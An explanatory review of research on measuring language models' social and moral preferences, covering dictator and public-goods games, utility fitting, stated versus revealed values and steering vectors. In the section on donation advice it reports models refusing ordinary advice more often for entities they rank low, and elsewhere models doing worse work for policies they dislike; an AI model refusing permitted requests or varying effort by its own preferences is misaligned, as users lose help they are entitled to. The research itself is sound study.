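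In a harder test, SVO slider scores had no detectable relationship with play in the Centipede Game.

### From choice menus to social dilemmas

In October 2026, Abels and colleagues compared two much larger sets of choices by three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They used only the models' answers, so the same method would work on a closed model. In simplified notation, they assumed that a model values an outcome as

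U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

Here X is the model's own total payoff, Y is its partner's and E is an environmental score. The weights m, q and e set the relative importance of money, the payoff gap and the environment. The share a splits the weight on money between the two players' payoffs. At a = 0 only the model's own payoff counts, and at a = 0.5 a token is worth the same whoever receives it. A positive q means inequality aversion. Unlike the Fehr-Schmidt function, this one gives the same weight to being behind as to being ahead.

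Abels and colleagues estimated these weights together with a discount on later rounds and error terms for lapses, choice precision, a tendency to repeat moves and limited planning.

The first set of choices came from fifteen instruments, ten established and five new. They included dictator-style budgets, social value orientation (SVO) allocations and a task in which the model could use tokens to retire EU emission permits. The second set came from three games, with 500 scenarios for each. Play lasted one to five rounds. In each round, the model and a scripted partner each received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

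In the public goods game, the number was the player's contribution. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risked a loss if their contributions fell short of a threshold. In the common-pool dilemma, the players drew on a shared stock that could collapse. The prompt always stated the partner's rule, so beliefs were less likely to be mistaken for preferences in the estimates.

Without instructions about what to value, all three models looked much less generous in the games than in the instruments. The estimate of *a* was about 0.5 in the instruments and close to zero in every game. The environmental weight was also high in the instruments and much lower in the games. The weight on the payoff gap was near zero in both, so inequality aversion explained little of what these models did.

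The difference in a has large consequences for behaviour. Suppose a model gets back 0.5 tokens for each token it contributes to the public good, and its partner gets 0.9. The model then loses half a token for each one it contributes. If the gap and the environment don't matter, it should contribute everything when a is above 0.36 and nothing when a is below. The estimates of a from the instruments would therefore predict full contributions, while those from the games would predict none.

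Poor planning could have produced some of this difference, so Abels and colleagues also looked at final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than the weights from the instruments predicted. This was especially clear for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept high payoffs and left their partners with low ones.

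### From one game to another

Abels and colleagues then wrote 24 persona prompts that told the models, in words, what to care about. Of these, 23 had defined target weights. The correlation between the intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the instruments.

Correlations can be this high even when many of the estimates are well off target, because many of the personas were extreme and easy to tell apart. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. When the intended weight on money was one third or one half, the average estimates in the games were almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.48 respectively. The models followed the broad direction of an instruction, but often would not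 have given a user the precise balance they wanted between two aims.

The next test used all the parameters estimated in one game, without refitting, to predict choices in another. The benchmark was an ideal player who maximised the instructed preferences. In most cases, the transferred parameters predicted the model's choice at least as often as the benchmark did, and they were more accurate in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. That game was also the best source of predictions for the other two. Transfer from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game was weaker. The predicted payoffs and environmental outcomes were further from the actual ones than the benchmark's.

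These forecasts all concern models that kept the same persona prompt in both games. They are good evidence that a model applies an instruction in a similar way across games, which is useful to anyone who deploys a model with instructions, but weaker evidence of a preference the model has without instructions. For uninstructed models, the evidence of consistency is that three separate estimates of a were all close to zero.

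Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game and each persona. This is a serious limitation, because Dong and colleagues found that retelling the public goods game as different stories changed how models chose.

### Unstable preferences or the wrong utility function

The gap between instruments and games could mean that the models' preferences change with the situation, or that their choices consistently depend on something the utility function leaves out.

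One possible explanation is the identity of the other player. In the games, the prompt gives the partner a fixed rule, such as copying the model's last move, and a model may treat such a partner as a program with no use for money. People also send different amounts in the trust game when their partner is simulated. The environmental outcomes differed too, since some instruments involved recognisable causes or real emission permits, while the games awarded abstract environmental units. A model could value lower emissions and ignore these units without contradicting itself.

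A tester could narrow down the explanations by keeping a game's payoffs and removing everything else. Suppose that in the last round of the public goods game above, the partner contributes 5 tokens. The model's eleven possible contributions then give payoffs ranging from 14.5 for itself and 7.5 for the partner to 9.5 for itself and 16.5 for the partner, with 12 each at the midpoint. The tester could offer the same eleven pairs as a plain allocation menu.

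If the model reliably contributed nothing in the game but chose 9.5 and 16.5 from the menu, no preference over the two payoffs could explain both choices, so the description would have to have affected what it chose. If it kept 14.5 both times, the original instruments must have differed from the game in their prices or amounts, and a more flexible function might fit both.

Random instability is the least likely explanation, since three different games gave similar values of a. A preference that depends on the setting fits better, but Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from errors in decision-making. Whichever explanation is right, these three models gave a partner's payoff less weight in games than their menu choices implied, which matters to anyone who wants a model to manage a shared resource.

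### Whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly

Other researchers have measured preferences over states of the world instead of sums of money. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a random utility model in which each outcome's utility is normally distributed. A single ranking explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

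Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models. They also ran an early test of whether the measured preferences carried over to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest. But the models were still choosing which outcome was best, so the test could not show whether they would do anything to bring it about.

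In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether measured preferences predict other behaviour in seven models: GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first measured each model's preferences over political policies and over saving the lives of different animals or people of different religions and nationalities. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fit.

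They then offered the outcomes as rewards. The models had to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident or a translation from Chinese. The prompt promised that if the text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. Each model did the same task once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the reward.

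Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. The percentages below exclude ties.

| First text | Second text | First text judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked reward | Low-ranked reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
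| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful reward | No reward mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering preferred rewards made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The interval is consistent with a small effect, but only one much smaller than the effect of asking for effort. The models could have done better, since asking for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, while texts written for high-ranked rewards were no better than those written with that prompt. Letting the models reason before writing did not help either. Larger differences in utility between the two rewards did not generally lead to larger differences in quality.

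*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online account of the experiments, explains that a strongly worded prompt failed to improve scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, so the researchers looked for writing tasks on which it did work. This selection favoured the request for effort. The 76.8% therefore shows that these tasks left room for improvement, but it does not show that such requests generally improve a model's work.

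The same account mentions a possible exception to the main result. Where the difference in utility was greatest, the high-ranked side won more often, apparently because models did worse work for policies they ranked very low. Together with the results for harmful rewards, this suggests that strong aversion may affect the quality of a model's work even if liking does not.

### Would a model believe the reward?

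A reader of that account objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. A model that does not believe in the sponsor has no reason to write better for the pandas, however highly it ranks them. The reply was that harmful rewards offered in the same kind of prompt did change the quality of the work. Two other AI models also examined the written reasoning and found signs of belief much more often than signs of suspicion.

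Neither point rules out that the model disbelieved the scenario. For example, a harmful reward might be funding for research into bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. A model trained to avoid helping with such weapons could respond to those words whether or not it believed in the sponsor. A model that accepts the premise in its written reasoning may be playing along, as people do with a hypothetical question.

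The models may also have treated the reward as irrelevant, because the prompt told them to focus solely on the essay topic and not to mention the sponsor. A conscientious translator may care more about one client's charity than another's and still translate equally well for both. This is only a partial explanation, because the models could write better when asked to. An agent that wanted the pandas saved, believed the offer and understood that the reward depended on essay quality would have written a better essay.

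A tester could make the reward more credible by giving the model a simulated account in which a donation appears after each success. If the model worked better for its preferred causes only after seeing several donations arrive, a good explanation of the earlier result would be that it had not believed the donations would be made.

Zhou and Ackerman's finding shows that outcomes a model ranks coherently may not work as incentives for effort. This is less relevant to a dictator game or a delegated purchase, where the model chooses the outcome directly and the result doesn't depend on its effort.

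### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

Stated rankings predict some of what a model does for its users. Slama, Souly and colleagues tested five frontier models from two unnamed providers in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (February 2026). They asked the models which entity they preferred in every pair from a list of 72, and turned the answers into a ranking. They also asked the models to rank 36 of the entities directly. The two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

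In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to. The advice closely matched the models' own preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user instead asked how to distribute $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

The first result is not very surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions and were asked about the same pairs. The advice prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The result still matters to users, who may not know that the advice follows a ranking the model already has in every conversation.

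Slama and colleagues also measured refusals by counting how often they had to repeat a request before a model gave a usable answer. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. In three of the models, 96–99% of refusals involving the most preferred entities cited the user's right to make a personal decision. For the least preferred entities, this fell to 51–61%, and claims of neutrality became more common.

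The rankings need not have caused the refusals. Controversy about an entity could cause a model both to rank it low and to avoid recommending it. Changing the model's preference and measuring refusals again would be a better test of cause.

Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences were much weaker predictors of how well the models worked for a cause. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about a passage and said that correct answers would earn money for one of the entities the models had ranked. Two models were more accurate when the money went to entities they ranked highly, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. For one of the two models that were more accurate, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred.

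Preferences made no significant difference on harder tasks, where models used tools to research questions or solve hacking puzzles. But that experiment covered only ten entities per model, with five runs for each task and entity, so it could have been too small to detect a small effect. An effect of less than one percentage point would also be hard to detect in Zhou and Ackerman's comparisons, so the two studies are compatible.

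Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training to be helpful may push a model to do well whoever benefits, so that its preferences have little effect on its work. Alternatively, the rankings may reflect associations learned from text, which are enough to order a list but not to direct longer work. If the first explanation is right, preferences could affect work more in models with weaker helpfulness training. A tester could check this by comparing versions of one model from different stages of training.

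### Stated principles and choices in particular cases

Economists have long known that people's stated preferences, the ones they report when asked, often differ from their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for the same gap in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether employees should be paid according to their contribution, and paraphrased each one ten times. They then described specific situations with two possible answers, each meant to express a different principle.

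The gap is the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often it chose the matching answer in particular cases. If a model endorsed a principle 90% of the time and followed it 53% of the time, the gap would be 0.37. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. On questions about equality and fairness, the gaps were smaller, at 0.203 and 0.248. On reciprocity, they were 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.288 for Gemini, but these figures are based on only four general questions.

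Some of the gap comes from the way Gu and colleagues matched principles to answers. They asked the model a general question about whether people value looks over money when choosing a partner. For the specific questions, they told it that it was Peter or Kate and asked whom it liked. A model could answer, without contradiction, that people generally value looks more and that Kate would prefer the man with the higher income. The pay example has a similar problem. Its specific questions asked why someone who had contributed less was demanding an equal bonus, which tests how the model explains a motive, not whether it favours equal pay.

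These averages exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave neutral replies to about 84% of the general questions even though the prompts asked for one of two answers. Gu and colleagues therefore could not determine which principles it favoured, although it did choose when given specific situations.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed how much the treatment of neutral answers matters. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. To get the stated ranking, they had the models compare the values in the abstract. To get the revealed ranking, they had the models choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two.

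When the models had to pick a side in both tests, the correlation between their results varied widely from model to model. It rose considerably when "equal preference" and "depends" were available in the abstract test only, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When those answers were available in both tests, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

Forcing a choice can add noise to the ranking. If a model has no preference between creativity and adaptability, its forced answer may depend on something as trivial as the order of the options. Allowing neutral answers removes such comparisons and leaves those where the model has a clearer preference. In the dilemmas, however, some models gave neutral answers nearly every time. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so these models' rankings of the 16 values depended on the few unusual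 cases in which they chose a side.

The three results measure different things, so they do not show the same models going from inconsistent to consistent and back. The last result mostly reflects how rarely the models committed to an answer. A study of social preferences must also decide whether to offer a neutral option. Adding "either is fine" to a dictator menu would show whether an even split expresses a preference or only a forced answer, but the tester would have to report how often the model chose that option as well as its remaining choices.

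Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt to test whether its choices in the dilemmas would then match the ranking more closely. The match improved slightly for a few models but got worse for many, including all the Claude models. This seems to conflict with the success of the persona prompts in Abels and colleagues' games. A likely reason is that a ranking of 16 values is harder to apply than a persona built from a few priorities, and the dilemmas, unlike the games, have no numerical payoffs.

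### Asking a model for its own weights

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether models describe their priorities better when asked about the exact decision they are about to make. In four medical problems, including heart disease and fever in children, GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout had to diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate prompts, the models estimated the probability of the condition and reported how much weight they gave to each kind of error.

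These answers are enough to predict a decision. For instance, a model that considers a missed disease five times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above one sixth, unless deferring is better. The reported weights predicted 24–60% of the models' decisions, compared with 61–82% for weights fitted to the decisions.

Yamin and colleagues appear to have scored the fitted weights on the same decisions used to fit them, which would have given those weights an advantage. The gap in accuracy between fitted and reported weights also varied by model. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the reported weights predicted 28% of decisions at best, and the fitted weights predicted 82%. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 60% and 61%, so the reported weights were about as accurate as the fitted ones, though neither was very accurate.

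A fairer test used the fitted weights to predict how much a model's decisions would improve if the prompt told it which costs to use. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. When the prompt instead gave the true probability of disease, to correct the model's beliefs, the correlation was −0.26. Given this probability, the models acted as if deferring had become more costly. Supplying beliefs to isolate a preference may therefore change the preference being measured.

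### Which kinds of transfer researchers have found

Predictions have worked best when the new task had the model judge similar outcomes again. Fitted utilities predicted choices between new pairs from the same list, and rankings of entities predicted donation advice and, less closely, refusals. Parameters from one social dilemma predicted choices in another when both used the same persona prompt. Stated principles sometimes matched choices in particular cases, but how closely they matched depended heavily on which answers the tester allowed.

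Choices from allocation menus have predicted behaviour in games less well. For all three models that Abels and colleagues tested, estimates from the menus overstated the weight the model put on its partner's payoff in games. A model's ranking of causes also did not reliably predict how well it worked for each cause. The only differences were in accuracy, and these were small and inconsistent.

None of these studies ran the most useful test for closed models, which is to measure how much a model gives away in a dictator game and then check whether that amount predicts how it bargains for a user.

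## What choices can show about a model's internal values

Suppose a tester ran that experiment and found that a closed model's giving in the dictator game predicted how it bargained for a user. The tester would then have a good reason to rely on the measurement. They would still need an argument with four premises to conclude that the model values fairness, meaning that something inside it represents how payoffs are distributed and causes its choices.

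| Premise | What a black-box tester can do |
|---|---|
| The choices are stable | Repeat the task, reword it and reorder the options |
| A utility function summarises them | Look for contradictions and measure how well the function fits |
| The summary holds in new settings | Predict choices that played no part in the fit |
| The best explanation is a value inside the model that causes the choices | Make rival explanations less likely |

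A tester can check stability, fit and transfer without seeing inside the model, but only on a sample of possible prompts. Any of the three can fail. Transfer failed, for example, when three models gave up less for a partner in games than their choices from allocation menus had predicted. The claim about causes is harder to check because it concerns what happens between the prompt and the answer.

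### An order that exists only in the average

A utility function can summarise choices only if the options can be put in some order. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this minimal requirement on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026. The models answered without written reasoning. Each prompt described two wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and an act of physical harm, and asked which was worse. Seven moral principles gave 21 pairs. With six sets of descriptions, two orders of presentation and five models, there were 60 complete sets of choices, each covering all 21 pairs.

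In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking, meaning that it picked the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time. Only eight sets met a stricter threshold of 90%, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

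Averaging a model's choices over the order of the options can produce a ranking that appears in neither order. Suppose a model compares three ways of dividing money, A, B and C. With the options in one order, it prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but A to C only 40% of the time, so its preferences form a loop. In the reverse order, the figures are 40%, 40% and 90%, which form a loop in the other direction. All three averages are 65%, so the model seems to rank A above B and B above C. A tester who averages over both orders should therefore first check for loops within each order.

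These prompts concerned moral wrongs, and models may rank sums of money more consistently. Wasson and colleagues also point out that a consistent ranking is necessary for weighing values but does not prove that weighing took place.

### Two models with the same score

Two closed models, Imitator and Weigher, could have identical scores on every published test but choose by different methods. Both split $100 evenly, and both have a fitted β of 0.6. Imitator finds the published experiment that most resembles the prompt and gives the answer that people usually approve of. Weigher works out both players' payoffs for each option, subtracts 60 cents from its own payoff for every dollar by which it would be ahead, and picks the option with the highest result. Their scores can't show which method each model uses. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call a version of this difficulty the facsimile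 problem, in which a model imitates reasoning without genuine understanding.

The tester needs a question on which the familiar answer and the calculated one differ. Suppose the model is paid in an invented currency, tals, and the other player in dims, with one tal worth three dims. The first option gives the model 30 tals and the other player 30 dims, and the second gives them 20 tals and 60 dims. Measured in dims, the first option gives the model 90 and the other player 30, though the matching numbers make it look fair. Weigher values the first option at 90 − 0.6 × 60 = 54 and the second at 60, so it chooses the second. Imitator chooses the first because the numbers match. If the tester then makes one tal worth one dim, Weigher switches to the first option, while Imitator's answer stays the same.

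*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes another kind of query, which tests how an agent responds as it has to give up more to keep doing something morally relevant, such as helping, and then repeats the test with a morally irrelevant behaviour. The second measurement matters because an agent that keeps helping no matter what it gives up may simply be inflexible. The experiments used agents trained by trial and error, not language models, but a tester could adapt the design by increasing how much a model must give up to choose an even split and, separately, to choose round numbers. If the model soon stopped choosing round numbers but kept choosing even splits, it would have a tendency specific to sharing.

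Real networks can switch from memorising answers to using a general method. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues in which a network learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training problems, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on new ones. With more training, it learned a general method and discarded the memorised answers. Its score on new problems revealed the change, since its score on the training problems was already perfect and could not improve.

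### Pairs that no set of queries can separate

No finite list of questions can rule out every rival to Weigher, because some possible model gives Weigher's answers to everything on the list and ignores the payoffs everywhere else. A less artificial example is a model that weighs payoffs unless the prompt contains one particular phrase. A tester who didn't know the phrase could send a billion questions without finding the difference.

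However, rivals that store answers soon become impossible to build. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of only 20 tokens, and no model has room for a separate answer to each. So if a tester correctly predicts a model's choices on many unfamiliar menus, the model very likely computes something from the payoffs.

A model's choices may still leave unclear what it computes. Suppose a third model, Forecaster, predicts what a fair-minded person would choose and gives that as its own answer. If the imagined person has a β of 0.6 and the predictions are perfect, Forecaster agrees with Weigher on every possible prompt, so no query could distinguish them, even though Weigher uses the payoff gap to choose and Forecaster uses it to predict a person's choice. Whether both models value fairness depends on what counts as having a value.

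### Four accounts of what having a value requires

A tester can describe a model's choices without making any claim about its internals. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests for language models. They use "trait" and "value" to mean systematic patterns in a model's responses, with no claim about an underlying psychological state. The best argument for this approach is that a model's behaviour affects users, so it is worth measuring and controlling whatever the model is like inside. On this account, Weigher and Forecaster have the same preference because "preference" is only a summary of choices. But a summary gives the tester little reason to expect the pattern to continue under untested conditions.

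**Interpretationism** also starts from behaviour but reaches a stronger conclusion. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by beliefs and desires. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom desiring something means being inclined to do whatever would help to achieve it if one's beliefs were correct. This view doesn't require finding anything further inside the system, which fits how people ordinarily attribute desires to one another without inspecting anyone's brain.

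*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies the argument to cases in which a model uses a new name to refer to something. This behaviour is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by describing the details of its implementation. For an interpretationist, that is direct evidence that the model has these mental states. An explanation in terms of the implementation may also exist, but the one in terms of desires would still be useful.

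An interpretationist would say that Weigher and Forecaster both value fairness, provided the pattern extends well beyond a few games. One objection is that language models only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that much human action also takes place in text, and that a person who could act only through text could still have desires. They are more concerned about whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. In 2024 they found models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Gemini 2.0 Flash shared more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", so it would be hard to interpret as pursuing any goal about payoffs.

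Other philosophers, notably Jerry Fodor, require **internal representations** that help to cause behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the requirement with a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program, called a probe, classified each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. This showed that the information was present, but the network might not have been using it. Researchers can test whether it was by editing the activity to represent a different board and checking whether the network's next move changes accordingly.

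The same test could distinguish Weigher from Forecaster. Weigher should have internal activity that tracks the payoff gap, and making that activity represent a smaller gap should make Weigher keep more money. Forecaster should also have a representation of the imagined person, and editing that representation should change the answer even if the represented gap stays the same. This account can explain why a pattern of choices holds and when it might break. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations. They add that desires also require stable dispositions to act, so tests of behaviour would still be needed even if a representation were found.

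Any values may also belong to **a character the model is playing** rather than to the model itself. A single word in the prompt more than halved what Llama 3.1 8B gave away. *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) found that telling GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B to follow a strategy, such as maximising their own payoff, moved their choices in that direction, while demographic details made little difference. The SVO profiles that Saponara and colleagues put into prompts had an effect similar to that of the strategy instructions.

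On this account, the helpful assistant that answers when nobody sets a persona is another character, produced by training and the system prompt. A tester should therefore treat the model and its prompt together as the subject of the test. But if training has made the default character hard to dislodge, the difference between the character's values and the model's may matter little to users. The account also leaves open what makes a character's preference real. If the division of money changes whenever the options swap places, the choices don't show a stable preference, whether they are attributed to a character or to the model.

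### Copying choices that reveal nothing

Imitator is an extreme case, but real models also copy human choices, sometimes without regard to what those choices mean. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, examined this in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B. They told the models that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, exchange one for one, and that people preferred, for example, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other with equal probability.

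The models took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency that people favoured. When the sure amount was 10 units, it equalled the lottery's expected value, so the models lost nothing on average by copying people. In that case, 37.5% of runs took it in the favoured currency but not in the other. When it was 5 units, half the expected value, 17% still did so.

People may have had a good reason to favour Tenits, so Yechiam and Tarabeih ran a second version in which people's choice gave no evidence of one. They told the models that people chose 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, as anyone indifferent between the currencies would. The models copied the choice about as strongly as before. In every run, GPT-4o's explanation included the inference that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

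They also described an invented experiment on bets to the models. The models gave losses more weight after reading that most people turned down a bet to lose $5 or win $6 than after reading that most people accepted such bets. It made no significant difference whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43. A model that treated the report as evidence about people should have been influenced more by the larger sample.

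Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models abstracts from real research reviews. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as much as gains after an abstract that reported a ratio of 1.96 in people, and 1.04 times as much after one that reported 1.07. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about human biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies. However, they told the models to answer using only the information provided, so the models may just have been following instructions in this experiment.

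All the human choices in these experiments were in the prompt, so the results do not show how much models copy from their training text. The experiments also tested choices about currencies and losses, not sharing. But the models copied people's taste in currencies less when copying cost more, which suggests that models can combine imitation with calculation.

A tester could adapt the 28-for-26 trick to giving by telling a model that people chose $6 each over $5 for themselves and $1 for another player. Even a selfish person would choose $6 each, so the report is no evidence that people value fairness. If the model then split other sums more evenly, it would be copying the surface pattern of an even split. A report that people gave up money for equality would be a worse test, because a model that cared about social norms would have reason to respond to it.

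### Written reasons are further output

Many models can explain their choices, and the explanations help predict those choices. Leng and Yuan tested eight models: early 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The models reasoned step by step and then chose between two divisions of points. In some games the other player belonged to the same group, or had helped or harmed someone.

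GPT-4o labelled each sentence of the reasoning with any value it mentioned, such as fairness or self-interest. Leng and Yuan then trained a standard prediction program on these labels and the payoffs, and tested it on combinations of payoffs it had not seen. It predicted between 73.9% and 97.8% of choices, depending on the model and game. In their results, accuracy exceeded 90% in only nine of 32 cases, although they write that it did so in most. Because the program also used the payoffs, its accuracy does not show how much the written reasons improved its predictions.

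A second analysis separates the two by comparing answers to the same prompt. In the basic game, mentioning the players' total welfare raised the chance of the more generous choice by about 30 percentage points in both GPT models and both Llama 3 models. Mentioning self-interest lowered it by 15 to 25 points in the GPT models.

Leng and Yuan regard the relationship between the values a model mentions and the choice it makes as causal, since answers to an identical prompt differ only through the random choice of words. Earlier words do affect later ones, but the words that mention a value may not be the ones that affect the choice. A model might happen to begin with "Option B looks better", then praise B's effect on total welfare, and then choose B. The mention of welfare would predict the choice even if the opening sentence had already determined it. A tester with enough control over the output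 could check by deleting or replacing the sentence about welfare and letting the model continue from there.

Even if a written reason changes the final choice, it doesn't show why the model wrote that reason. The model produces both its explanation and its answer one token at a time, and asking it to explain the explanation only produces more text. Imitator could write fluently about fairness by imitating published discussions of the dictator game. Leng and Yuan distinguish a model's stated values from any it may have internalised in training.

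Asking a model for its reasons can also change its choice. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 and Mixtral chose more generously, and Llama 3 70B chose more selfishly. The reasoning therefore can't simply be a report of a preference the model already had.

### Changing the features behind giving

With an open-weight model, researchers can look for the cause directly. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, released in April 2026 and revised in October, does this for Llama 3.1 8B. The study began with the two dictator prompts that differed only in whether they said "generous" or "selfish".

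The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of each prompt, in all 32 of its layers (the successive stages of its computation). Many signals overlap in this activity, so they used a sparse autoencoder to re-express it as a combination of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and they often have a recognisable meaning. The researchers measured how closely each feature matched the difference in activity between the generous and selfish prompts. They repeated this for eight more pairs of prompts with different sums, wordings and synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", and kept only the features that pointed in the same direction every time.

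The 2,048 strongest features made up 0.024% of the total and were most common in the middle layers. Some made words such as "zero" and "minimal" more likely, while others did the same for "split" and "equal". The researchers also identified 327 features that were relatively more active in quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and another 328 that were relatively more active in problems that take several steps of reasoning.

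Next, they gave the model the generous prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the reasoning-related group lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point difference between the two prompts. Replacing the quick-judgement group lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random selection of the unclassified features lowered it by 0.6 points. Making the reverse replacement under the selfish prompt had similar effects in the opposite direction.

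Finally, they combined the differences in both groups into a single steering vector and applied it to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. Adding the vector moved gifts towards an even split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. It also worked in games they hadn't used to build it. As an investor in the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without the vector, 43.2% when they added it and 2.8% when they subtracted it. Public goods contributions and ultimatum offers moved in the same directions. Answers to three numerical puzzles barely changed, which suggests that the vector wasn't simply disrupting the model's handling of numbers.

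### What control over giving leaves open

The researchers changed the model's internal activity while keeping the prompt the same, so their result is much stronger evidence of a mechanism than any pattern of answers could be. It also supports the idea that the model reuses some of the same internal mechanisms across games. The evidence is not enough to call what they found altruism.

Adding the vector raised the smallest offer the model would accept as responder in the ultimatum game. Greater concern for the proposer's payoff should lower that minimum, so the result fits a concern for equal shares better than altruism. A simpler possibility is that the vector pushes the model towards larger numbers, since gifts, contributions, investments and minimum offers all went up. The puzzles are only partial evidence against this, because a push that would change an open choice may leave a well-learned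 answer unchanged. A better check would be to ask how much the model would keep, since a push towards larger numbers would raise that amount and generosity would lower it.

This vector, like Cook and colleagues' control vectors, may reflect obedience to instructions. The features it captures may also differ from those that produce the model's usual gift. Researchers could test this by switching off the captured features under the neutral prompt and seeing whether giving changed. Subtracting the vector is a different intervention because it pushes the model towards the selfish state instead of removing the features' influence.

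The meaning of the features is also uncertain. The researchers call their labels descriptive and say that they have not fully worked out how the features interact. A feature that promotes the word "equal" might respond to the payoff gap, or only to a prompt about sharing. To test this, researchers could keep the wording fixed, vary the recipient's payoff and see whether the feature's activity changed with it.

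Even complete answers to these questions would not settle whether Llama values fairness, because the four accounts require different things. If the features did track payoffs, they would meet much of what Fodor's account requires. An interpretationist would give more weight to the vector's effects across several games, but would also look for a similar pattern in the model's ordinary behaviour outside them. Someone who thinks the model is playing a character could say that the vector changes which character it plays. For someone who treats preferences only as summaries, the experiment matters if it improves predictions.

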